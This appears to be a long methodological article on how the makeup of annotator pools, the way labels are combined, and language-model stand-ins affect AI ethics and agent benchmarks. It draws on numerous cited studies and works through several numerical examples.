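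GPT-4o-mini applied a single standard to every model, and that standard may have been closer to the views of liberal and White raters. Its scores therefore don't show that these raters are better teachers of emotional awareness. Conservatives and Black participants described more of the replies as emotionally aware, so they may have had a different idea of what emotional awareness involves. Two experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time on 50 replies, but that doesn't show whose views its standard reflects.

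The experiments also had no comparison with people shuffled randomly between groups, like the one Orlikowski and colleagues ran in their study of toxicity labels. Different people had rated different replies, so two random halves of the same group would probably also have produced somewhat different models. A shuffled comparison would show how much of the 3 to 5 points comes from differences between the groups.

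Agreement within the groups was low. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A model trained on "conservative ratings" therefore learns from people who often disagreed about whether a reply was toxic.

### Keeping disagreement or taking a majority

Ali and colleagues found that how they combined toxicity ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. They trained models on the same ratings, combined in five ways, and measured how far toxicity fell compared with the untrained models.

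| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity, in points |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 24.2 |
| The average for each reply | 22.9 |
| The majority rating for each reply | 15.8 |
| One person's rating for each reply | 14.6 |
| Only replies on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 8.4 points more than majority vote did, more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority vote suppresses minority views.

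The amount of data can't be the main reason majority vote did badly. Averaging also leaves one rating per reply, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many examples, which could explain part of its advantage.

Ties are a more likely reason. Each reply had about three raters, who chose from a five-point scale, so they could easily give three different answers. The researchers broke ties at random, which may be why majority vote did little better than one person's rating. An average keeps some information from all three ratings. With five annotators and a yes-or-no question there are no ties, so majority vote would probably lose less information.

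Raters disagreed about 85% of the replies, so training only on the unanimous ones discards most of the data. Projects that drop disputed items to get "clean" labels make a similar choice.

A model that becomes less toxic by learning from every rating can still reflect some groups' views better than others'. The experiment supports keeping individual ratings for training, but it doesn't measure whether the resulting model serves minorities better.

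### How sampling changes which chatbot wins

Two larger studies tested whether a different pool would prefer a different model. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries took a survey, and most then talked with some of 21 language models and rated the replies. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One small model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those from Asia.

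Some of this movement is noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that with random samples of 100 people, any of the top ten models could rank highly. Participants also chose their own topics, and some models did better on controversial subjects than on everyday ones, so a regional difference in ranking may partly reflect what people talked about. The researchers reduced this problem by using a balanced set of conversations.

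Their most useful experiment treated a small sample of people as a jury that chooses one model for everybody. They drew juries in seven ways: 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from a representative sample, or 100 people who were all men, all White or all aged 45 and over. Each jury chose the model it rated highest, and the researchers checked how much other people liked that model. They ran the experiment separately for the US and the UK.

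Smaller juries were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. In the US, juries of men made worse choices for the population than representative juries of the same size. White juries' choices suited the American population as a whole at least as well as those of representative juries, but were worse for people who weren't White.

An overall average can improve while a minority's outcome gets worse. A project that tests a new pool only by comparing total scores could miss this, so it should also calculate the score for each group.

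No choice of jury would have satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model in the US won only 45% of the time when people saw it alongside three others, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked at random.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) ran a similar comparison with 23,404 people in the US and the UK and 28 models. All three work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. Participants talked with two models at once and said which was better. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34, fifth among Americans aged 55 and over, and tenth among older people in the UK.

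Ranks can exaggerate such differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart, so a small change in preference could move one past several others. Petrova and colleagues' results are also weak evidence about ethics scores, because participants judged the two models equal on "trust, ethics and safety" 65% of the time, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations seldom raise ethical issues. To learn whether groups rank models differently on ethics, researchers need to show people situations in which the models might do something wrong.

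### Reweighting the annotators a project already has

A project with an unbalanced pool doesn't always have to collect its labels again. It can reweight the ones it has by post-stratification, as the Moral Machine researchers did for their American players. Each person's weight is

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{group's share of the chosen population}}{\text{group's share of the pool}}$$

Suppose 90 liberals and 10 conservatives judge an agent that disobeyed its manager to warn a customer, and 40% of the liberals and 70% of the conservatives call it a violation. That is 43% of the pool. To represent a population that is half liberal and half conservative, we give each liberal a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and each conservative a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The weighted result is 55%, so the majority label changes from "no violation" to "violation".

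This correction costs precision, because the result now depends heavily on ten people. Course notes from Colorado State University give the formula that Pew uses for this loss, called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the weights}}{\text{mean of the weights}}\right)^2$$

The weights in the example have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.33, so the design effect is 2.78. Dividing 100 by 2.78 gives an effective sample size of 36. The 100 paid annotators therefore provide about as much information as 18 liberals and 18 conservatives would have. The margin of error on the 55% is about 15 points in either direction, which is too wide to show whether most of the population would call the act a violation.

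Adding more liberals would hardly help, because with only ten conservatives the effective sample size can't exceed 40, however many liberals there are. Adding 30 conservatives would raise it to about 111 and reduce the margin of error to about 9 points. A project that can afford a few more annotators should recruit them from the group with the largest weights.

Reweighting individual items is often impossible because some groups have no answers to reweight. If a project draws five annotators per item from this pool, 59% of the items will have no conservative annotator. The project can still estimate each group's overall violation rate and reweight those rates if it assigned items to annotators at random. To estimate labels for individual items, it needs a statistical model that uses a group's answers on other items to predict the missing ones.

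Petrova and colleagues used a model to estimate how each age, ethnic and political group departs from the average preference. The model pulled the estimates towards that average, and the researchers then combined them using population shares. Other projects that include political groups will need to get those groups' shares from a survey or election results, because the US and UK censuses don't collect data on politics.

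Reweighting can't account for a group that is missing from the pool, because calculating the group's weight would require dividing by zero. A model could fill the gap only by assuming that the missing people resemble some other group, and the project has no data to check that. Reweighting also doesn't make the people in a group typical of it. Ten conservatives recruited from one university would still represent that university, however large their weights.

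### Estimating the range for an agent benchmark

These studies concern images and chat, and none asked people to judge an AI agent's actions, so applying their results to agents is an inference. The arithmetic is the same for agents, but a project has to measure $p_g$ on its own items.

Someone who knows only how many acts are disputed can still check whether a different pool could change a ranking. Agent X would have 150 violations if a pool flagged none of its disputed acts and 200 if it flagged them all. Agent Y would have between 100 and 250. These ranges overlap, so the order could depend on the pool. A third agent with 20 clear violations and 60 disputed acts would have at most 80 violations, so no pool could give it more than X as long as people agreed about the clear acts.

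That condition is the weak point of the check, because agreement within a small team is poor evidence of what outsiders think. A project should therefore have a second pool judge some of the undisputed acts too.

The second pool doesn't have to be large. Sixty people from a missing group who each label 20 acts would provide six labels for each of the 200 contested acts in the example. If a fifth of the variation in their labels comes from differences between individuals, as in the earlier worked example, the group's average flag rate would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

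The project shouldn't put that average into the majority formula, though. Suppose annotators flag contested acts 62% of the time on average, but half of these acts have a 94% chance of being flagged and the other half have a 30% chance. The majority would then flag 58% of them, not the 72% that the formula gives for an average of 62%. The pool matters most for acts near an even split, and the average doesn't show how many of those there are.

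Redrawing the labels act by act, as Rastogi and colleagues did for images, is safer. For each act, the project picks a group at random according to the shares it wants to test, picks one of that group's labels for the act, and repeats this until it has five labels. It then takes the majority label for every act and counts each agent's violations. Doing this 1,000 times for each of several plausible pools shows how often each agent has the fewest violations. Because few people supplied the labels, each repetition should also start by redrawing the annotators, so that a few unusually strict people aren't taken to represent their whole group.

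## Whether language models can stand in for missing annotators

Reweighting can't supply the views of people who never labelled anything, so researchers with no conservatives or no Nigerians in their annotator pool may consider using a language model instead. Models can roughly estimate what a large, familiar group thinks of an item, but they are much less reliable at estimating how one group differs from another, which is what these researchers need.

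A project can use a model in two ways. It can let the model label items in place of people, as most of the agent benchmarks described earlier did, which works if the labels match those of the population the project wants to represent, and not only those of the few people who checked the model. It can also tell the model to answer as a member of the missing group, which works if naming the group brings the model's answers closer to those its members give. In both cases, a project that wants to record disagreement needs the model to reproduce the spread of people's answers as well as the average.

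### Whose labels a model's resemble

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 downloadable language models with American annotators who had rated the offensiveness, politeness or intimacy of short texts. The models had 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the annotators supplied 43,402 ratings on five-point scales.

The researchers compared whole sets of ratings, because averages can hide a difference. Four men rated one comment 2, 2, 3 and 3 for offensiveness, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5. To turn the men's ratings into the women's, we would have to move them by one point each on average. This is the earth mover's distance (EMD), and the similarity score is

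$$s = 1 - \frac{\text{EMD}}{4}$$

because 4 points is the greatest possible distance. The men and women score 0.75, and identical ratings would score 1.

When the prompt mentioned no demographics, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of White and college-educated annotators, and equally close to men's and women's. For models tuned to follow instructions, the kind most people use, similarity was 0.047 higher with White annotators than with Black annotators, a small difference of about a fifth of a point on the rating scale.

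In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) looked for the annotators most like each of four small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters). They scored how far each human label was from the model's prediction, and summarised each annotator by the three quartiles of these scores. They summarised the model the same way, but used only its "ghost predictions", labels it predicted that no human had given that text. They then selected the quarter of annotators in the 21-country study of offensive comments whose summaries were most like the model's. If the model resembled no group in particular, that quarter would include about 25% of each group.

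The nearest group changed from model to model. Indian women aged 18 to 30 were nearest to one Qwen model (32% of them were in the closest quarter) but furthest from a smaller Qwen model (22%). Indian men aged 30 to 50 were nearest to one Llama model, and women of that age from Oceania were nearest to another.

When Lai and colleagues built the models' summaries from three other datasets, all four models were still nearest to the women from Oceania (28% to 29%) and furthest from young men from sub-Saharan Africa (21% to 22%). Lai and colleagues suggest that the text used to train the models underrepresents African views.

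The evidence for this is weak. The group contained 169 African men, so chance alone could easily produce any share from 19% to 31%. The published shares also correspond to counts out of 676, which is four times 169. This suggests that the comparison pooled the annotators' summaries from all four models, which would make the models look more alike than they are. The method compares patterns of mismatch, so a "near" annotator may not have given the same labels as the model. A project can't assume from this study that its model labels the way any particular group does.

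### The same label for different reasons

Larger models often match people's moral labels. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models with human annotators on 500 items from ETHICS, a well-known set of short moral questions, with 100 items for each of five kinds of judgment. Three annotators from a pool of five labelled each item and, for three of the five kinds, picked reasons from a fixed list. The models did the same task.

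Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of three human annotators on 88% to 89% of the items. Most items were fairly easy. Pairs of annotators also agreed 88% of the time, which implies that only about 18% of items split the three annotators two to one.

The models' reasons matched the annotators' less well. In one item, a driver says he doesn't have to pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators said it was irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model said it was morally wrong. Across all the items about excuses, "irrelevant" was the annotators' most common reason (38%), and "morally wrong" was the most common for the three leading models (57%).

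The next table shows how often pairs chose the same reason. Where each member could choose several moral principles, it gives the number both chose divided by the number at least one chose. The middle column includes the four smaller models.

| Reason given | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles, excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
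| Main reason, excuses | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Main reason, fairness | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

People's reasons overlapped with one another's only slightly more than with the models', so the models weren't far outside the human range. But the leading models were strikingly similar to each other. If three models all flag the van-buying agent, the project has much less than three independent opinions. *PreAct-Bench* found a related problem. People spread their ratings of how likely an agent was to do something unethical fairly evenly over a six-point scale, while most models' ratings, including GPT-5.4's, bunched at the extremes.

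Annotators and models that give the same label for different reasons can disagree when the case changes. In another item, a man says he deserves a customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three annotators found this reasonable as a return for good service, but the three leading models did not. However, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its label, and Machidon and colleagues do not claim that they are.

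All five annotators had a broadly Central European background, so the 89% figure doesn't show how well the models would match Nigerians or Indonesians, who might give different labels to the items that divide people most.

### Why 0.624 is not evidence about outsiders

*PreAct-Bench* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.624 between GPT-5-mini and the human annotators, compared with 0.464 among the humans. This difference alone does not establish that the model captures a shared human view better than any one person does.

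But GPT-5-mini wrote the trajectories, so its "labels" are the answer key, which the annotators had to guess from unfinished runs. If two annotators each match the key 84% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their agreement, corrected for chance, is 0.68 with the key but only 0.46 with each other. Alpha can therefore be higher between annotators and the model than among annotators just because annotators make mistakes.

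The screening described earlier raises the figure further, because it removed the workers who agreed least with the key. Only this pool of graduates labelled the trajectories, so the figure would be 0.624 even if most of the world disagreed with the key.

### Telling a model which group to represent

Occhipinti and colleagues also put a demographic profile in the prompt and checked whether the ratings moved towards that group's. For the instruction-tuned models, this made almost no difference to the average similarity between the models' ratings and the groups', because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Similarity rose slightly for White men (by 0.009) and fell for Black annotators (by 0.033). On offensiveness, it fell by 0.074 for Black annotators, 0.035 for Asian annotators and for women, and 0.087 (about a third of a point on the five-point scale) for Black women.

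The groups that gained were mostly those the models already matched well, although annotators with only a high school education also gained and those with graduate degrees lost.

The next table shows the mismatch on offensiveness between each group's real difference from the average annotator and the shift that naming the group produced, in points on the five-point scale.

| Group named | Real difference | Shift in the models' ratings |
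|---|---|---|
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |

The models exaggerated a difference for Black annotators and produced one for women that the human ratings didn't show. Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as moving towards a stereotype, but that isn't the whole explanation. Instruction-tuned models tended to move away from human ratings whenever a profile made them harsher, which suggests that they were already harsh enough. A profile that makes such a model harsher by the right amount can still increase its error. Using the project's existing labels to correct the model's general harshness first might remove part of the harm.

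Larger models matched people better overall, but size had almost no correlation (0.02) with how much a profile helped. Base models, which haven't had instruction tuning, moved closer to every group when the prompt named it, but they gained only 0.014 on average after starting 0.077 behind instruction-tuned models.

The human ratings in this comparison are also uncertain. The offensiveness ratings come from POPQUORN, which has about eight ratings per comment, often including only one or two from Black annotators. The racial gaps in that dataset also became uncertain when Maurer and colleagues accounted for differences between individuals. The confidence intervals for the effect of naming a group reflect differences between the models, not between the annotators. The shift for women is the more reliable finding, because women made up about half the annotators and their ratings hardly differed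 from the average.

Rastogi and colleagues got a more encouraging result with the DIVE images, whose ratings differed modestly by raters' gender and ethnicity. They asked a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters to rate the images, and calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, between its ratings and people's. The correlation was about 0.02 without demographic information and rose to 0.23 when the prompt included a rater's gender, age group and ethnicity. Adding examples of real ratings didn't raise it further.

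Before the prompt named a group, the correlation was 0.02, so the model was close to guessing. Afterwards it was between 0.22 and 0.25 for every gender, age group and ethnicity. The model may have improved simply because it was told to take a person's point of view, without having learned anything about particular groups. Rastogi and colleagues could have tested this by comparing the ratings it gave as a young Black woman with the ratings of both young Black women and older White men. If the model's ratings fitted both groups equally well, naming the group added nothing. They call the model's ability low and note that the model is small by current standards.

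### Asking for a forecast

A project can instead ask a model to predict what people will say, which can give a different answer from asking for the model's own verdict. In the 2026 study *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, models predicted that people would give more weight to loyalty when they were close to the person involved, but the models' own decisions hardly took loyalty into account. Someone who wants to know how annotators who value loyalty would label an act should therefore ask for the prediction.

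*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that language models can forecast a group's judgments. At least 50 Americans from each gender group studied had judged each of 120 online comments toxic or not. Models estimated what percentage of a group would call each comment toxic, and did so more accurately than individual people given the same task. A single model estimate for women was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

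That is less impressive than it sounds. The typical error of an estimate is

$$\sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{k}}$$

where $k$ is the number of independent answers averaged. Women's own labels have no bias as an estimate of what women think. If half of all women would call a comment toxic, the variance of one label is 0.25, so four labels have a typical error of 25 percentage points and 100 labels have an error of 5. Asking the same model again hardly helps, because most of its error is bias, which averaging doesn't reduce.

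Still, a dataset with five annotators per item may have only one or two women for each, and a model could estimate women's judgments more accurately than so few labels would. The models' estimates got worse for smaller and more specific groups, which are the most likely to be missing. People also did better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Letting a model reason before answering sometimes made its estimates worse, because it began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of estimating people's reactions. Amin and colleagues warn against extending their results to moral judgments without testing them there.

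*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on country differences, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, in 13 combinations of language and country. The researchers measured the gap between a model's answer and the country's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The model either answered without being told a country, played a person from the country, or predicted how such a person would answer.

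| Model | No country named | Playing a person | Predicting a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Prediction worked better for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which the two methods were about equal. The improvements were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and smaller on trust in institutions and democracy.

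The remaining gaps look large partly because of the scoring. Each model gave one answer per question, and Wedgwood and colleagues compared it with all the answers from that country. If 60% of Egyptians say yes and 40% say no, the best single answer still leaves a gap of 0.4. The figures therefore understate how accurately the models represent each country's views. They also show why one answer from a model can't replace a group of annotators who disagree. Asking the models what percentage of people would give each answer would be a fairer test and more useful to an annotation project.

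The ecological fallacy can affect a model's answers too. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* bases the conclusion in its title on the European Social Survey, which is repeated across Europe. Models also simulate some countries better than others. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found the main inequalities in two separate international surveys.

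These surveys ask about general values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares three models newer than GPT-5.4 (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4) with survey answers from 29 European countries and Israel. None of these studies tested whether a model can predict how religious or political groups would label an AI agent's conduct.

### Training a model on annotators' own labels

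Training a model on real labels should work better than prompting it, because the model can learn how annotators actually labeled instead of relying on their group's reputation. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) built such a model, DEM-MoE, in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. It sends a text, along with the annotator's identity and demographic traits, to two or three of several small networks, called experts, and combines those experts' predictions of the rating. Annotators with similar traits can share an expert, so the model can learn about a group from all its members.

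On a toxicity dataset with 17,172 annotators, DEM-MoE predicted ratings more accurately than five other models in every demographic group. It also did well at predicting ratings of offensiveness and of how doctors talk to patients. It did worse at predicting safety ratings of chatbot conversations, where demographics predicted little. It also needed many labels for each combination of traits.

In four of the five datasets, at least 85% of the annotators in the test data had also appeared in training. Some of DEM-MoE's success may therefore come from learning how particular people label, as with the earlier models that learned to recognise individuals. The toxicity result is more promising because only 40% of the annotators overlapped, but Xu and colleagues didn't report results separately for new annotators. DEM-MoE can help fill gaps in a group that has already supplied many labels, but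 it has no data to learn from if a group has supplied none.

The researchers also tried to fill such gaps with synthetic labels by telling an ordinary language model to answer as a person with given traits. The table shows the average error of the best overall model, Llama 3.3 70B, and of a method that gives every text the dataset's average rating. Safety is rated on a three-point scale and the others on five-point scales.

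| Task | Always guessing the average | Llama with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Toxicity | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| Offensiveness | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Politeness | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Doctors' communication | 0.87 | 1.02 |

On the last two tasks, the synthetic labels were less accurate than predictions that ignored both the text and the annotator. Adding synthetic labels to DEM-MoE's training data helped with offensiveness and chatbot safety, did little for politeness and didn't help with doctors' communication. Labels from randomly chosen profiles helped more than labels from profiles picked to add diversity, so the benefit may have come from more data rather than better coverage of missing groups. Xu and colleagues say that synthetic labels should never replace labels from real and diverse people.

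Even training a model on human answers can remove the differences a project wants to keep. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that training on survey answers erased variation between cultures, as did the general training developers give a model after it has learned from text.

### Correcting a model with a small human sample

A project can still use a model's forecasts if it gets some labels from the missing group. Suppose an agent benchmark contains 1,000 acts, and a model predicts that conservatives would flag 50% of them on average. The project picks 100 of the acts at random and has conservatives judge them. They flag 62%, while the model had predicted 52% for the same acts. The model was 10 points too low, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 acts is 60%. In general,

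$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{model's rate on all items} + (\text{human rate} - \text{model's rate})_{\text{checked items}}$$

The correction removes the model's average bias even if the bias is large. A good model reduces the margin of error because it accounts for some of the differences between acts, but a poor one can make the margin wider than it would be with the human labels alone. The project should calculate one estimate with the model and one from the human labels alone, then keep the more precise one. The labels on the checked acts should come from many different conservatives, not a few prolific ones.

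This corrects the overall rate but not the label of any single act. To rank agents, the project needs a separate correction for each one, because the model's estimate might be 10 points too low for one agent's lies and 10 points too high for another's data leaks.

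## How to choose whose judgment counts and report the choice

With enough labels, or a model corrected against a few labels, a project can estimate how conservatives, Nigerians or car dealers would judge an agent's act. It still has to decide whose judgment becomes the label. No measurement can settle that choice, which depends on what the score is supposed to show. A benchmark of rule-breaking needs a published rule and people trained to apply it, while a benchmark of how people judge an agent's conduct needs a wide pool of annotators and a record of how their judgments divided.

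### Five candidates

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a paper on the ratings companies use to train chatbots, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three reasons to listen to annotators. Annotators may extend the developer's judgment to items the developer has no time for. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, so that their decision counts because of who they are, even if the developer thinks it is wrong.

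The simplest candidate is the developer. If the developer chose the labels, it is clear who must answer for the harm an agent does. The researchers behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, openly took this approach, and Coyne quotes their statement that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". This becomes a problem when a developer scores its own agent. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that companies building AI systems "cannot credibly evaluate their own products", and the company that sent out the van-buying agent has an obvious interest in a definition of "violation" that leaves out bluffing.

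A written code makes that kind of self-interest easier to spot. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends the company's published rules for its models partly because outsiders can read and criticise them. But a code still reflects the values of whoever wrote it. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec, and publishing it lets other people object without giving them a vote. Codes also have gaps, and even TenetBench's specialists sometimes disagreed about whether an answer broke a clause.

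Trained experts can fill some of those gaps. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six people with legal training attended a session on the EU's AI Act and then scored how likely excerpts of technical documentation were to comply with it. Three of them judged each excerpt and wrote down their reasons. Crowdworkers could hardly have done this. But legal training is much less help in judging whether an honest person would have tried the van bluff than in judging whether it was fraud.

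The people an agent affects may notice harms that experts miss. Fleisig and colleagues count lived experience as a form of expertise and point out that a model's decisions affect some people more than others. Someone who has sold a van to pay the rent knows how much a few hundred pounds can matter. The strongest objection is that affected people are often parties to the dispute. The lie cost the seller money and saved the buyer money, so a pool of sellers would represent only one side. Fleisig and colleagues also warn that repeated requests for labels can burden a small community without giving it anything in return.

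Choosing annotators who represent the public avoids picking a side, which suits agents that will deal with everybody. Some philosophers argue that randomly chosen people can hold legitimate power over the rest of us, and Coyne compares a representative group of annotators to a "mini-legislature". But a majority can be wrong. Majorities in Nigeria and Sweden disagreed about homosexuality in Pew's survey, so one of them is mistaken unless right and wrong vary by country.

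Condorcet's jury theorem, often cited in defense of majority vote, supports it only when each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. If five annotators each have a 70% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 84% of the time, and a larger group does better. But if a shared prejudice lowers each annotator's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time, and adding annotators makes it less accurate.

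Coyne advises developers to choose whose judgment counts by the kind of question, so one benchmark may need several pools of annotators. Whether the van agent said something false is a question of fact, which anyone can answer by reading the log carefully. Whether the trade expects such bluffs is a fact about a community, so the project should ask a sample of dealers and buyers. Reasonable people may continue to disagree about whether bluffing is wrong. Coyne thinks either the developer or a representative sample of the public can decide such questions, and favours the public when the decision greatly affects other people.

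A project shouldn't recruit a representative sample of the public and then remove the people who disagree with its staff. The InstructGPT team tended to reject annotators who agreed with it less than 75% of the time, which made sense because it wanted labels that matched its own preferences. Coyne warns that a company doing the same while claiming to follow the public would be passing off its own decisions as the public's.

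### Asking for opinions or asking people to apply a rule

Annotators learn from the instructions whose judgment to apply. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call annotation descriptive if annotators are invited to give their own views and prescriptive if they are asked to apply one stated view. They consider neither better in general, but they criticize datasets whose creators didn't deliberately choose one, because the resulting labels provide neither a real survey of opinion nor a consistent standard.

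To show the difference, they randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

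Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the second group had more similar values than the first. Its members agreed because they were applying the same document. Their high kappa, like that of the small teams that learned a shared rubric, is not evidence of moral consensus.

The third group had a definition and a question about criteria, yet its members disagreed about as much as the people who reported their feelings, which should worry anyone who builds agent benchmarks. This was one small experiment on tweets, and some kinds of misconduct are easier to define than hate speech. Still, a project that gives annotators one sentence on what counts as an ethical violation will probably collect their personal opinions and may then report them as findings about a rule.

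Prescriptive labels suit a benchmark that tests whether agents follow a particular policy or law. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), annotators judged 120 recorded agent episodes with the policy, the full transcript and the agent's actions in front of them. They gave each episode three labels, each for a different aspect, without seeing any automated judge's verdicts. Descriptive labels suit a benchmark that claims to measure how ethical some population considers an agent's actions, or that aims to find out which acts are contested.

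A prescriptive rule moves the choice of values to whoever writes the rule. Suppose the guidelines for the van negotiation include the rule "An agent must not state anything it knows to be false." All five annotators will mark a violation, including the two who see nothing wrong with bluffing. If the rule is instead "An agent may bluff about price and rival offers, but not about the goods," all five will mark no violation. The annotators agree perfectly both times, but the labels reflect only the rule writer's opinion of bluffing.

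That is why an audit has to cover the people who wrote the guidelines. The annotators still matter a little, because they must use their own judgment where the guidelines have gaps. Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group of annotators even for this kind of work. They also see an advantage in writing the values down, because people can then challenge them.

### Five ways to record a three-to-two split

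If the project asks for annotators' own views, it then has to combine them. The table shows five methods applied to the split over the lying agent, assuming that the three people who object are private sellers and the two who don't are dealers.

| Method | What the dataset records |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Violation |
| Average severity, from 0 to 4 | 2.4, if the three objectors give 4 and the others give 0 |
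| Full distribution | 60% violation, 40% no violation |
| Results by group | Private sellers 3 of 3, dealers 0 of 2 |
| Jury of stated composition | Depends on how many seats each group gets |

Majority vote produces a clear decision, but it is hard to defend when the same people lose every time, because they don't get the wins that often lead people to accept a loss. Oesterling and colleagues studied chatbot conversations and found that the rules learned for most demographic groups marked as unsafe some that the majority had called safe.

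An average reflects how strongly people object, but it hides the split, because five people who all find the lie moderately bad could also average 2.4.

Keeping the distribution avoids both problems, and it helped when Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity ratings. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) calls this a soft label, as opposed to a single hard one, and notes that a project can also get one by asking each annotator for a probability. But three out of five is a very rough estimate of opinion, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 88%, so the dataset should give the count as well as the percentage. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative distribution for a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. Even with a soft label, a company that has to block the agent or release it must still choose what share of objectors is too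 large.

Results by group show who disagrees, which a distribution can't. But they aren't useful for one item with five annotators, because the three objectors would be exactly the three private sellers one time in ten even if occupation made no difference. Group results become useful when a project combines results from many items and many people.

In *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022), a developer describes who should fill each of a jury's 12 seats, for example six women and six men. A model trained on existing labels predicts how each annotator in the dataset would rate a new item. The program then fills the seats at random with annotators who fit the description, repeats this 100 times, and reports the median jury's verdict and how often the juries disagreed. It can also search for the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict.

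In the van example, suppose 80% of private sellers and 30% of dealers would call the lie a violation. In a jury with six of each, an average of 6.6 members would object, which is a majority. If two of the private sellers' seats went to dealers instead, the average would fall to 5.6, which is less than half. Moving two seats can therefore change the verdict, and a developer who has to publish the jury's composition must explain why those seats went to one group and not the other.

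Gordon and colleagues tested the method on about 107,000 social media comments that people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. An ordinary classifier's predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 points on average, and by 1.12 for Black annotators. Their model reduced the average error to 0.61 overall and 0.65 for Black annotators. When the model used only annotators' groups and not their individual habits, its average error was 0.81, which fits the earlier evidence that groups explain much less than individuals do.

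They also asked online moderators to design juries. The juries in the 16 usable designs had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool, and their verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on about 14% of comments. Some of that difference must come from the better model rather than the new jurors. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to run the same model with a jury that matched the original pool.

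A jury makes the choice of people visible, but that choice can still be a bad one. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could choose a biased jury, or blame the jury for a decision the company is responsible for. The jurors are also predictions of how people would judge, so they can't discuss the case, and the developer can include only the kinds of people who labelled the original data.

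### Asking the public about the rules

Because whoever writes the rules has so much influence, some researchers have asked the public to help write them. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, did this with Anthropic, which trains its models partly on a list of principles called a constitution. They recruited 1,002 US adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, casting 38,252 votes.

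A program sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. Each statement $s$ then got a score for "group-aware consensus", the product of the shares of each group $g$ that agreed with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.72. If 95% and 40% agree, the score is only 0.38, however small the second group is. The researchers kept statements that scored above roughly 0.72, a cut-off they chose so that the public's constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's.

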